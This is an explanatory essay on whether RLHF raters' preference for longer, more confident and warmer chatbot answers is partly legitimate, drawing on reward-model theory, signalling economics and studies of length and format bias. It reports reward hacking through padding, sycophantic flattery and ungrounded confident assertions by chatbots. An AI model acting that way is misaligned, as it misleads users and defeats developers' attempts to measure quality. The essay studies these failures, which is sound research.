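# Whether length, confidence and warmth are partly legitimate signals of response quality

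## How ratings become rewards, and what makes a cue legitimate

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human opinion. People compare pairs of answers and say which they like better, and the companies adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. These people tend to favour longer, more confident and warmer answers, and the models have come to write that way. This isn't obviously a fault, because an answer can be long either because it is thorough or because it repeats itself.

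The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems. RLHF exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Lambert points out that this is far easier than writing a good answer.

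### From comparisons to scores

A *rater* is a person who compares or scores AI answers, and a *judge model* is a language model that does the same job. Usually, the rater reads a prompt and two answers, then marks a point on a scale. A typical scale has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain choice between the two answers, which discards much of the detail, including how sure the rater was.

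Those records are *preference data*, which pair the winning and losing answers to each prompt. The winner is only the answer the rater preferred, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong. The same chapter lists wordiness, formatting habits and *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice) among the biases in such data, and observes that developers don't think to cover many of these biases in the criteria they give raters. It also leaves open whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, which matters because that is the person an answer can flatter.

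Not all preference data come from paid raters, and "human preference" can be a loose description of what a chatbot learns from. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets. The first held 19,600 examples of long answers to open-ended questions, labelled by people. The second held 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, and readers' upvotes determined which answer in each pair was preferred. No person judged the third, which had about 40,000 pairs. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, and the one it wrote under an instruction to be unhelpful was treated as the worse answer.

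A *reward model* turns the comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard way to fit one uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$. The chance that a rater prefers $A$ is the exponential of $A$'s score divided by the sum of the exponentials of both scores. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the leader about 73%, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

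The formula does not include the rater's reasons. A choice is recorded the same way whether the rater made it for accuracy, tact or tidy layout. Preferences are many-sided, and *Lecture 8*, a set of slides that goes with the RLHF Book, describes them as "squashed into one number". Suppose the longer answers in a dataset are also more informative, and raters choose them. A reward model that counts facts and one that counts words would both fit those choices well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons, so a feature that has no bearing on quality can be impossible to tell from one that does.

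Developers then put the reward model to work on the *policy*, which is the language model that writes the answers. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the policy from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with:

$$\text{objective} = \text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

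The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the departure is penalized. Lamparth and colleagues give the known solution. If one answer scores a point more than another, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of writing it by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about seven when $\beta$ is 0.5 and nearly 150 when $\beta$ is 0.2. Real training runs only approach this optimum, but a modest preference in the scores can still become a strong tendency in the policy.

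A simpler way to use the reward model, called best-of-N, involves no further training. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This also favours whatever the reward model scores highly, but only among answers the policy would have produced anyway.

### Length, confidence and warmth

Length, confidence and warmth are *surface features*, properties of an answer's phrasing that a writer can change without changing what the answer claims. For example, suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the plain answer is "About ten minutes."

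Length is the number of words in a response. The answer "To get a firm yolk, boil the egg for about ten minutes" becomes longer if it is followed by "Ten minutes or so in boiling water is the time to aim for." The second sentence is *padding*, meaning extra words that add no useful information. A sentence about cooling the egg under the tap afterwards would also make the answer longer, but it wouldn't be padding because it would change what the answer claims.

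Confidence is how sure an answer sounds, as in "Ten minutes, no question." Its opposite is *hedging*, wording that marks a claim as uncertain, as in "Probably about ten minutes, though it may vary." Confidence fits the definition of a surface feature least well, because a statement of certainty is itself a kind of claim. That claim can be checked, at least over many answers, by measuring *calibration*, the match between expressed confidence and how often the claims prove right.

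Warmth is friendliness of tone. A warm answer about boiling an egg might say, "Lovely, a proper breakfast! About ten minutes will do it," which gives the same cooking advice as a neutral answer. If the user insisted that three minutes gives a firm yolk and the answer cheerfully agreed, that would be sycophancy, and both the tone and the advice would be wrong.

### Part of quality, evidence of quality, or neither

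A *cue* is a surface feature that a rater uses, knowingly or not, to judge how good an answer is. A cue's influence can be legitimate in two different ways, and much of the disagreement about length, confidence and warmth comes from confusing the two.

A feature is *part of quality* if it makes the answer better for the person who asked. Someone who asks for an 800-word speech needs more than 200 words, however good those words are. A feature is *evidence of quality* if it tends to appear in good answers without itself improving them, as a doctor's tidy handwriting might be a sign of care without making the treatment any better. Many features are neither, and whether an answer begins with a vowel is probably one of them. The same feature can also be part of quality for one request and irrelevant to another, as length can be for a speech and a question about boiling an egg.

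"Spurious" is the usual insult for an undeserving cue, and it needs a definition. Lamparth and colleagues supply one. Take the prompt and all the other listed features of the answer as known. The feature in question is spurious if expected quality is then the same whatever value that feature takes:

$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{prompt, other features, this feature}] = E[\text{quality} \mid \text{prompt, other features}]$$

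This is a form of conditional independence (strictly, independence of the average). A spurious feature can still be correlated with quality, and so be evidence of it when one knows nothing else about the response, but it adds nothing once the rest is known.

The verdict therefore also depends on which features "the rest" includes. Length may well drop out as spurious if they include the claims an answer makes, but it will often count as relevant if they include only tone and layout, because it then stands in for the missing claims. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may class length as relevant for this sort of reason. People who disagree about whether length is spurious may therefore be disagreeing about which other features to include.

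The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a framework for cues of this kind long before people rated chatbots. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, explain it with cases such as a forecaster who must judge tomorrow's weather from today's readings, each of which is fallible. The model distinguishes how closely a cue tracks the truth from how heavily people rely on it. Brunswik called the first "ecological validity", and the second is cue use. Researchers later used "ecological validity" to mean whether a laboratory finding holds in the outside world, as *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"* recounts, so the plainer "cue validity" is safer.

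People's reliance on a cue need not match its validity. In a study from the 1950s, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. With four scores from the test as cues, the median correlation between estimated and real IQ was 0.47. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, the best weighted sum of those cues reached only 0.479, so the typical clinician did almost as well as any weighted sum could. But some clinicians relied on cues that had no validity, and others ignored cues that had some.

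That study could answer both of Brunswik's questions because it could check judgements against an IQ test. Many studies of judgement have no such measure and can describe only how people weigh cues, which Dhami and Mumpower call a single-system design. Preference data usually have the same limitation. They can show that raters use length as a cue, but not whether the cue is valid, because that requires an independent measure of which answer was better. A finding that raters prefer longer answers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they are wrong to do so.

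### An invented example

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of answers that differ in length, the longer answer is better in 65 pairs and the shorter one in 35. Length has some validity as a cue here, because choosing the longer answer would be right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

The second set of pairs in this example consists of *content-matched comparisons*, in which the two answers make the same claims and differ in one surface feature, here length. The longer and shorter answers in these pairs are equally good, so the number of words did not make the longer answers better in the first set. Perhaps those answers tended to contain more useful facts. Length in this example is evidence of quality but not part of it, and it becomes spurious once we know which facts each answer contains.

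(Real content-matched pairs are hard to make. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them back, so that both versions would carry the marks of rewriting. Yet their sample pair for length, on the benefits of exercise, has a longer version that recommends at least thirty minutes a day. The short version has no such advice.)

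A rater in the invented example who lacks time to check the facts may well be right to use length as a stand-in for them. If the rater can check only 20 of the first 100 pairs properly, tossing a coin for the other 80 would get about half of those right, for a total of about 60 out of 100. Choosing the longer answer for those 80 would bring the total to about 72.

But this rater's choices overstate how often the longer answer is better. The longer answer wins about 13 of the 20 checked pairs and all of the other 80, so it wins about 93 of the 100 pairs when it deserved to win 65. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model with length as its only input would score the longer answer about 2.6 points higher, while a lead of 0.6 would match the real odds. Length therefore gets about four times its proper weight, even though the rater behaved sensibly.

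Even if length gets the proper weight as a sign of quality, rewarding it that much may be a mistake. The rater was guessing the quality of answers that already existed, whereas a reward changes which answers the policy will write next. If the policy can add words without adding facts, it can earn the reward for length without improving its answers. This is *reward hacking*: raising the score without raising the quality that developers wanted the score to measure. Rewarding length might still make answers more informative if the policy's easiest way to write more is to include more information. But because the policy may add empty words instead, training should perhaps not reward length, even though the rater was right to use it. Removing the reward can cause other problems, as Lamparth and colleagues found when a length penalty made a model overconfident.

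### The two positions

One view is that longer, more confident and warmer answers are often more thorough, decisive and helpful, so raters who favour them are partly right. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise, because longer answers may be more informative.

The other position is that length, confidence and warmth are mainly spurious signals of quality, and that rewarding them encourages padding, bluffing and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue this about length and flattery, criticizing reward models and judge models for "prioritizing superficial patterns over substantive qualities".

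## The case that these features are partly legitimate

People who think raters are partly right make four arguments. The arguments support different conclusions, and only some are relevant to what developers should reward.

### Style has value of its own

In an appendix to his textbook, Lambert agrees that RLHF changes style but argues that style is not superficial, because it is "intertwined with what the information is". He is responding to early critics who dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer", meaning that it changed how a model phrased things and did nothing more important. He points out that writers can produce a bestseller by retelling familiar stories, as Yuval Noah Harari did with the popular history *Sapiens*.

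Meta's Llama 3 chat models did extremely well on Arena, a website where members of the public compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Lambert reports a general belief that the models won votes by having a more fun personality. He writes that if RLHF did nothing except make models more fun, "that is delivered value". On this view, fun is part of quality, so raters are not wrong to vote for it.

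Lambert also prints a pair of answers that shows how hard it is to separate style from information. Both come from versions of an open model called Tülu 3, and both explain what RLHF is. One version had learned only from example answers. The other had also trained on preference data, by a method meant to hold length down. Its answer is nearly twice as long all the same, with a five-point list and headed sections on applications and challenges. Lambert judges the information to be similar. But only the longer answer explains that a system can infer a reward from comparisons between pairs of actions, which is the heart of the method. Perhaps a numbered list gives a model room for points that it would otherwise leave out. (The longer answer also has a closing paragraph about what researchers are "actively working on", which few readers would miss.)

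So "it's only style" is a poor objection, but showing that style matters doesn't show which style is best. The Llama 3 example counts against length, since Lambert describes those models as more succinct than their rivals. He also thinks many developers made their models too "chatty", his term for long answers, heavy formatting and emojis. He says chatty models made huge gains on automatic leaderboards, which are scored by a judge model, without matching gains on Arena. Some models also got worse at other things. Alibaba's Qwen developers reported in 2023 that preference training had improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

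Lambert's example of chattiness done right is Starling Beta, a model from March 2024 whose training made its answers longer and moved it up ten places on Arena. He thinks the extra length was good enough to help voters. He may be right, but the model would also have risen if voters simply liked longer answers.

The argument from fun also applies mainly to enjoyment. People know whether they enjoyed an answer, so their preference nearly settles that question, but they can easily be wrong about whether the answer was thorough. Lambert himself says that longer answers can "feel more thorough, helpful, or even trustworthy" to people who judge them quickly.

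### Cues help people who can't check everything

A rater who can't check every claim does better by using a valid cue than by guessing, as in the invented example of the 100 pairs. The most developed version of this argument concerns confidence. In 1995 J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen described what they called the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb which assumes that people express confidence in proportion to what they know and that listeners find confident people more persuasive.

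In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Pulford, Colman and colleagues explain the idea with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava has heard from her sister that one of the two places is much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. The worst outcome for both is to disagree and miss the meal. Ava will probably sound surer, and Ben does well to go along with her even if she never says why. Thomas and McFadyen proved that when two people want the same outcome but have different information, following the more confident person reliably leads them to the best joint choice.

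Pulford and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people behave as this theory predicts. In the first, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture of the suspect that the partner couldn't see. On the key trials, one student's picture was a good likeness and the other's resembled nobody in the line-up. The students could talk for up to two minutes before each wrote down a choice. Each earned 40p if they agreed on the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

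In a pilot study, people who worked alone with the poor pictures picked the right face only 7% of the time. Students with those pictures picked it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. They also influenced their partners, but less. People with the good pictures scored 73% alone, and students who had them scored 66% after the conversation.

An easier task gave a much larger effect. Forty-one pairs judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, and the student with better evidence persuaded their partner on 86% of trials, compared with 8% for the student with worse evidence. In the third experiment, 39 pairs did the same task, some face to face and some by instant message, and the two groups did about equally well. This gives some reason to think the heuristic could apply to chatbots, which usually communicate through text alone.

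Still, the students had more reason to defer than a rater has, because their payments rewarded agreement for its own sake, and raters aren't paid for agreeing with a chatbot. In the pilot study for the shapes task, people with good evidence were right about 90% of the time and people with poor evidence 53%. If two partners with those success rates each relied on their own judgment, and their errors were unrelated, they would earn about 20p each per trial. They would earn about 38p each if both followed the better-informed partner, and about 31p each even if both followed the worse-informed one.

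The students did not rely only on confident wording, and pairs using instant messages seldom discussed how sure they were. In the third experiment, the student with better evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and students who went first more often also persuaded their partners more often. A rater comparing two finished answers side by side cannot use this timing. The heuristic could also fail, since among students with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities were more persuasive.

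The heuristic also works only when the two people want the same thing. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a sensible buyer who doesn't believe a used-car dealer's confident promise that a car will last five more years. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) later gave 55 pairs a version of the shapes task in which a player earned the most by being the only one to get the right answer. The better-informed players initially withheld the right answer on 31% of trials. They wrote down the right answer 97% of the time, but the last answer they gave their partners was right only 91% of the time.

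Evidence that length can signal quality comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers give the best articles "featured" status after an extensive review. Blumenstock's *Size Matters* (2008) tested how well word count alone could predict that status. According to AcaWiki's summary, he compared the featured articles with 9,513 random ones. He classed articles of more than 2,000 words as featured and shorter ones as ordinary, and was right 96.3% of the time. More sophisticated methods barely improved on this.

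The figure is less impressive than it looks because the sample had about six ordinary articles for every featured one. Calling every article ordinary would have been right about 86% of the time. Lipka and Stein (2010), in *Identifying Featured Articles in Wikipedia*, used a harder test, with equal numbers of featured and ordinary articles, all longer than 800 words. Classifying these articles by length was correct for 79% of biology articles and 89% of history articles, where guessing would give 50%. Length was therefore still a good cue, though it was less reliable among articles of 1,500 to 2,500 words, which differ less in length.

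Lipka and Stein did better with a method that used three-letter sequences as a measure of writing style, which correctly classified 96% of biology articles and 92% of history articles. So the surface of a text can be very good evidence of whether it will pass a review, but whether it is evidence of quality depends on the reviewers. Comprehensiveness is one of the things they want in a featured article, and they may have favoured long articles because they looked comprehensive. Blumenstock was cautious too, and AcaWiki quotes him as saying that "we can only conclude that long articles are featured, and featured articles are long."

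All this supports using such cues to judge existing work, but not rewarding writers or models for producing them. Wikipedia's editors presumably weren't writing to reach 2,000 words. If the site had promised featured status to every article above that length, padding would have been the easiest way to earn it, and the 2,000-word rule would probably have stopped working. The confidence heuristic has the same weakness. It works only while people sound sure in proportion to what they know, and developers undermine that condition when they reward a model for sounding sure.

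### Sometimes the manner is part of the help

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot because a clinic has called her back for more tests after a mammogram. A good answer will tell her that most people who get such a call turn out not to have cancer. An answer that first acknowledges that the wait is hard is better than one that gives only the same medical information, because she is frightened as well as uninformed.

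If that's right, warmth is part of quality here, and a policy that makes responses kinder also makes them better in part. This argument can therefore justify rewarding warmth, as Lambert's can justify rewarding fun, whereas an argument that such features are useful cues to quality can't justify rewarding them.

But this argument justifies rewarding warmth only where warmth does some good. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol probably doesn't need reassurance. The argument also doesn't excuse bad advice. If the woman waiting for test results asks whether she can skip the appointment, a kind answer still has to tell her to go, and telling her she can skip it in order to please her is sycophancy. The argument also needs evidence that a kind tone helps, and research on clinicians' empathy is an obvious place to look. Preference data may not settle the question, because a paid rater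 comparing the two answers isn't waiting for test results and has to guess what would comfort someone who is.

The equivalent argument for confidence is that a clear recommendation helps people who have to act, even when the evidence is fairly weak. Imagine a man who must choose between a fixed-rate and a variable-rate mortgage by five o'clock. An answer that only lists six considerations on each side leaves him with the hard part, which is weighing them. Suppose the fixed rate has a 60% chance of being the better choice, and a mistake would cost him £2,000 either way. He should take the fixed rate, just as he should if the chance were 95%.

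However, a recommendation can be clear without sounding confident. "Take the fixed rate, though it's close" tells him what to do without overstating the certainty. The caveat matters if he has another option, such as paying an adviser who could settle the question for certain. If the recommendation is 60% likely to be right, the adviser is worth up to £800 to him, which is the 40% chance of a mistake times its £2,000 cost. If it is 95% likely to be right, the adviser is worth only £100. An answer that sounded certain in both cases would lead him to turn down advice he ought to buy. So people who must act have a good claim to decisive answers, but those answers shouldn't overstate their certainty.

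### The right amount depends on the request

The philosopher Paul Grice gave this argument its classic form in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), an essay on what people expect of one another when they talk. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice was less sure about the rule against giving too much, because extra information might only waste time. But he thought it could also mislead listeners, who may assume it has some point.

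Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, apply the same idea to reward models. They call length "a context-specific factor in human evaluations" and argue that different queries call for different lengths. They therefore object to reward models that treat longer answers as better for everyone. They also object to earlier attempts at correction, which in their view ignored the legitimate influence of length and so made reward models less accurate. They propose to vary the influence of length with the query.

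In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat the preference for length as a flaw that policies exploit. They trained a small model to predict an answer's reward from its length alone, then retrained the reward model so that its scores would follow that prediction as little as possible. But in discussing limitations, they question whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero. People often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and some users explicitly ask for long answers. If the true correlation is above zero, a method designed to remove it entirely overcorrects.

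With one of the two models Zhao and colleagues tested, the correction reduced the reward model's agreement with raters from 81% to 74% on pairs where the raters had chosen the longer answer, and raised it from 57% to 66% on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers attribute the loss to the reward model no longer relying on a shortcut, and they note that policies trained with the corrected scores did better on other tests. But if some of those longer answers were in fact better, part of the loss may have been a real loss of accuracy.

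They also plotted reward against length before the correction. Reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), then levelled off and in some cases dipped. Grice might have expected a similar pattern, with a penalty for saying too little and little benefit from going on too long. But the curve combines many requests, so it can't show whether the reward model favoured the right length for any particular one.

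If the right length depends on the request, both a fixed bonus and a fixed penalty per word are mistakes. This doesn't vindicate raters who favour the longer answer regardless of the question, since they will be wrong whenever it calls for a short one. Defending raters' preference for length would require showing that it varies with what the user needs.

Grice's maxim of quantity concerns information rather than words, and his separate maxim of manner asks speakers to be brief. A hard question may therefore justify a more informative answer, but it doesn't justify padding. The argument extends easily to warmth, since a letter of condolence needs more of it than a correction to a spreadsheet. It works less well for confidence, because how sure an answer should sound depends mainly on the evidence, whatever the user asked for. Another of Grice's maxims covers this by asking speakers not to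 say things for which they lack adequate evidence.

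## The case that they are mainly spurious

Critics of raters' preferences argue that a rater who picks the longer or more confident answer usually hasn't found out whether it is any better. If so, the preference is poor evidence of quality, and developers who reward it will mostly get longer and more confident answers. These critics can still grant that long answers are often thorough and that a frightened patient deserves a kind word.

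### Raters judge what is easy to see

Raters can see at a glance that one answer is twice as long as another. Checking the facts may take a search or some expertise, and a rater with many comparisons to do has little reason to check. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how much raters miss by giving them answers with deliberate flaws.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress. Six answers were about 100 words long and six were about 50. Each set of six had one correct answer, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors were more obvious, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day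 and at least five hours of Netflix to relieve stress.

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons between these answers. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged a sample of 200, though they qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country rather than knowledge of the subjects. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 also served as judges. The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess. A 100-point lead means an answer should win about 64% of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

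| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Factual errors had little effect on the crowd workers' ratings. The ratings imply that a correct long answer would beat a long answer with three major errors only 59% of the time. The answer with major errors would beat a correct answer half as long 58% of the time, and it rated slightly above a correct answer with bad grammar.

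The experts did much better, and their ratings imply that a correct long answer would beat a badly wrong one 83% of the time. But they rated a long answer with three minor errors about the same as a short correct one, and both judge models clearly preferred the long one. GPT-4 sometimes pointed out major errors in an answer when explaining its choice, yet still preferred that answer to a short correct one.

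Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language to find out whether the crowd workers had noticed the errors but cared more about detail. GPT-4 now rated short correct answers well above long ones with three minor errors for accuracy, by 1158 to 993. The crowd workers probably had not noticed the errors, since their accuracy ratings were nearly the same for short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955).

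A defender of the raters can reply that the finding applies to hurried people and that the solution is to hire careful ones. The experts took about two minutes over each comparison, while the crowd workers had to wait only 20 seconds before answering. Wu and Aji also gave long and short answers the same flaws, so length could not indicate accuracy. Relying on length would have failed here even if it works on ordinary answers. The study therefore shows that crowd workers don't check accuracy, but not that length misleads them about the answers they usually see.

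Some of the advantage of longer answers may also have been legitimate. A 100-word answer has room for more advice than a 50-word one, and the experts preferred the longer answers more strongly than the crowd workers did when judging helpfulness. The judge models' instructions also listed "level of detail" as a criterion.

The reply is a stronger defense of length than of crowd workers' preference data. On the 200 comparisons that both groups judged, crowd workers and experts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so developers who want experts' preferences will have to pay experts to provide them.

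### A signal works only while it is costly to fake

Relying on a cue makes sense if the cue tracks quality, and in 1973 the economist Michael Spence gave a classic account of why some cues do. An employer can't see which applicants are able, but can see which ones have written a letter specially for the job. Suppose such a letter is worth $50 to any applicant because it improves the odds of being hired. Writing it takes $20 worth of effort for an able applicant and $80 worth for a weaker one. Only the able applicants will write one, so an employer who favours tailored letters will hire better people, even if the letter itself is of no use.

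Now suppose that software writes the letter for free. Everyone gains by sending one, so everyone does, and the employer learns nothing from it. A letter that cost every applicant $20 would be just as uninformative, because the argument depends on the letter being harder for some applicants to send than for others.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found something close to this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers advertise small jobs and freelancers bid for them. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. They therefore rely on cover letters for much the same reason that raters rely on length.

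The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored the applicants' letters for how closely they addressed the job. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, raising that score by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as lowering the bid by $26. In the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a $15 cut.

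Employers had good reason to lose interest. Before ChatGPT, hired freelancers whose letters scored three points higher on the 18-point scale were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, the score no longer predicted success. The time freelancers spent on an application still did, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer judge it from the letters. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. Letters from the tool averaged 155 words, compared with 89 for letters before ChatGPT.

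Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that employers had paid extra for general qualities such as good grammar and a professional tone, even before ChatGPT. Employers had paid for evidence that the applicant had read the advertisement, which took the average applicant about a minute and a half to read and answer. AI destroyed that signal by making writing easy, but general polish may never have been much of a signal.

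Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the researchers' model of the market, and nobody has observed such a shift.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same website around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so freelancers who tailored their letters themselves lost some of the benefit too. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get applicants more interviews.

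Spence's argument applies fairly directly to chatbots. A person who writes a long answer about pensions has usually had to know something about them, but a chatbot can produce the three-hundredth word as easily as the first, whether or not it has anything to add. It can also write "certainly" as easily as "possibly". On his argument, neither length nor confidence should separate a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

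That conclusion is too strong, because a signal can be reliable even when it is easy to fake. In Pulford and colleagues' study, nothing stopped the students from bluffing, yet the better-informed partner usually prevailed when both partners wanted the same result. Chatbots also learned to write from human text, in which people with more to say often said more. Some of that link may survive in chatbots' answers, even though they can easily write at length with little to say.

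Cui and colleagues found that when cover letters became easier to write, employers turned to freelancers' work histories, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or job completion, although they call this result preliminary. Raters are worse placed to adapt, because a rater who compares two anonymous answers has no work history to consult. The obvious substitute is to check the facts, which is the work that the cue was supposed to save.

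### The data can't separate a feature from what came with it

If raters care only about facts, but every answer in the data contains one fact for every 20 words, the two reward models described earlier could explain the same choices. The one that gives a point per fact will produce the same scores as the one that gives a point per 20 words. Testing them on pairs held back from the same dataset won't show which is right, since those pairs follow the same pattern.

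The two reward models give different scores only when an answer breaks the pattern. If someone pads a five-fact answer from 100 words to 200, the first model still gives it five points, but the second gives it ten. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the second model predicts that raters would choose the padded version over the original more than 99% of the time, even though they would see no improvement.

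Some comparisons in real preference data will pair a short, informative answer with a long, empty one, and enough of these could teach a reward model to separate length from quality. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that reward models tend to rely on length anyway because it is an easy shortcut. The paper treats length as a confounder, a feature so closely correlated with what raters want that a model can learn one in place of the other. A reward model that has done this can score almost perfectly on held-out data and still fail on new kinds of answer.

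An ordinary reward model scored 4,000 answers, and its scores rose strongly with length. This doesn't show that the model was wrong, because scores would also rise with length if the longer answers were better.

To correct length bias, Shen and colleagues trained a large reward model together with a much smaller one. They added random noise to the smaller model's input so that it would learn little except length, then discarded it after training. The method assumes that whatever a small model can learn from noisy text is not what people want. Like Zhao and colleagues' correction, it overcorrects if length is partly a legitimate sign of quality.

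An example from Shen and colleagues illustrates the risk. A user asks for a sentence containing the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine". The policy trained with the ordinary reward model uses the proverb correctly in two sentences about repairing a car promptly. The policy trained with a corrected reward model writes, more briefly, that fixing a leak "is a stitch in time saves nine". Shen and colleagues present the car answer as the failure, but many users would probably choose it.

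The argument from ambiguous data also counts against people who are sure that length is spurious. If ordinary preference data can't show that raters were rewarding thoroughness, it can't show that they were rewarding mere length either. A good content-matched comparison could remove this ambiguity. Critics can still fairly say that a developer who has only ordinary data shouldn't assume that the reward model learned to value the right thing.

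### A hundred examples can be enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much data it takes to bias a reward model toward a particular format. They removed every example containing the format from a public dataset, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had the format, such as a bulleted list. They tested the resulting reward model on 200 pairs that differed only in that format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted answer about half the time.

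Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

The percentages could be so small because Zhang and colleagues had removed all the other lists. The added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists, and every one of them favoured lists. But nearly every pair in an ordinary dataset differs in length, so a hundred or so added pairs would be outnumbered by thousands of others. The experiment is more worrying for rare features, perhaps including compliments to the user.

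Another result from Zhang and colleagues is stronger evidence. When they left the data's ordinary formatting unchanged, the reward model chose answers with bold text 89% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time over otherwise identical ones. Yet they describe the format biases in that data source as less pronounced than in the others they examined. A fairly mild imbalance seems to have become a strong preference, but GPT-4 supplied the labels, so the result doesn't show that the same happens with human raters.

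Features closer to warmth can have similar effects on a judge model. When two answers were otherwise the same, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the one with exclamation marks about 80% of the time and the one with an affirmative tone about 89% of the time. People voting on Arena also tended to prefer both, but Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger.

Developers can remove much of a reward model's preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to produce two scores, penalized one of them for rising or falling with the amount of formatting, and kept only that one. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models stayed about the same overall and improved on reasoning questions, which suggests that the preference had contributed little to accuracy. But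 they had first removed the test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, which were the pairs that could have shown whether formatting was ever a useful guide.

### Confidence without grounds

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that asserting something without justification is a fault even when the claim is true, so this objection to confident wording doesn't depend on how often confident answers are wrong. The argument starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. DeVilling thinks human ratings push chatbots towards bullshit in this sense, because raters like assured answers and can reward them whether or not the chatbot has any grounds for them.

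In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks a chatbot for the time in Tokyo and it replies 3:47 PM. When the user objects, the chatbot admits that it has no access to the current time. Even if the answer had happened to be true, the user would have had no good reason to rely on it. Asserting something implies that you are in a position to know it, and the chatbot wasn't.

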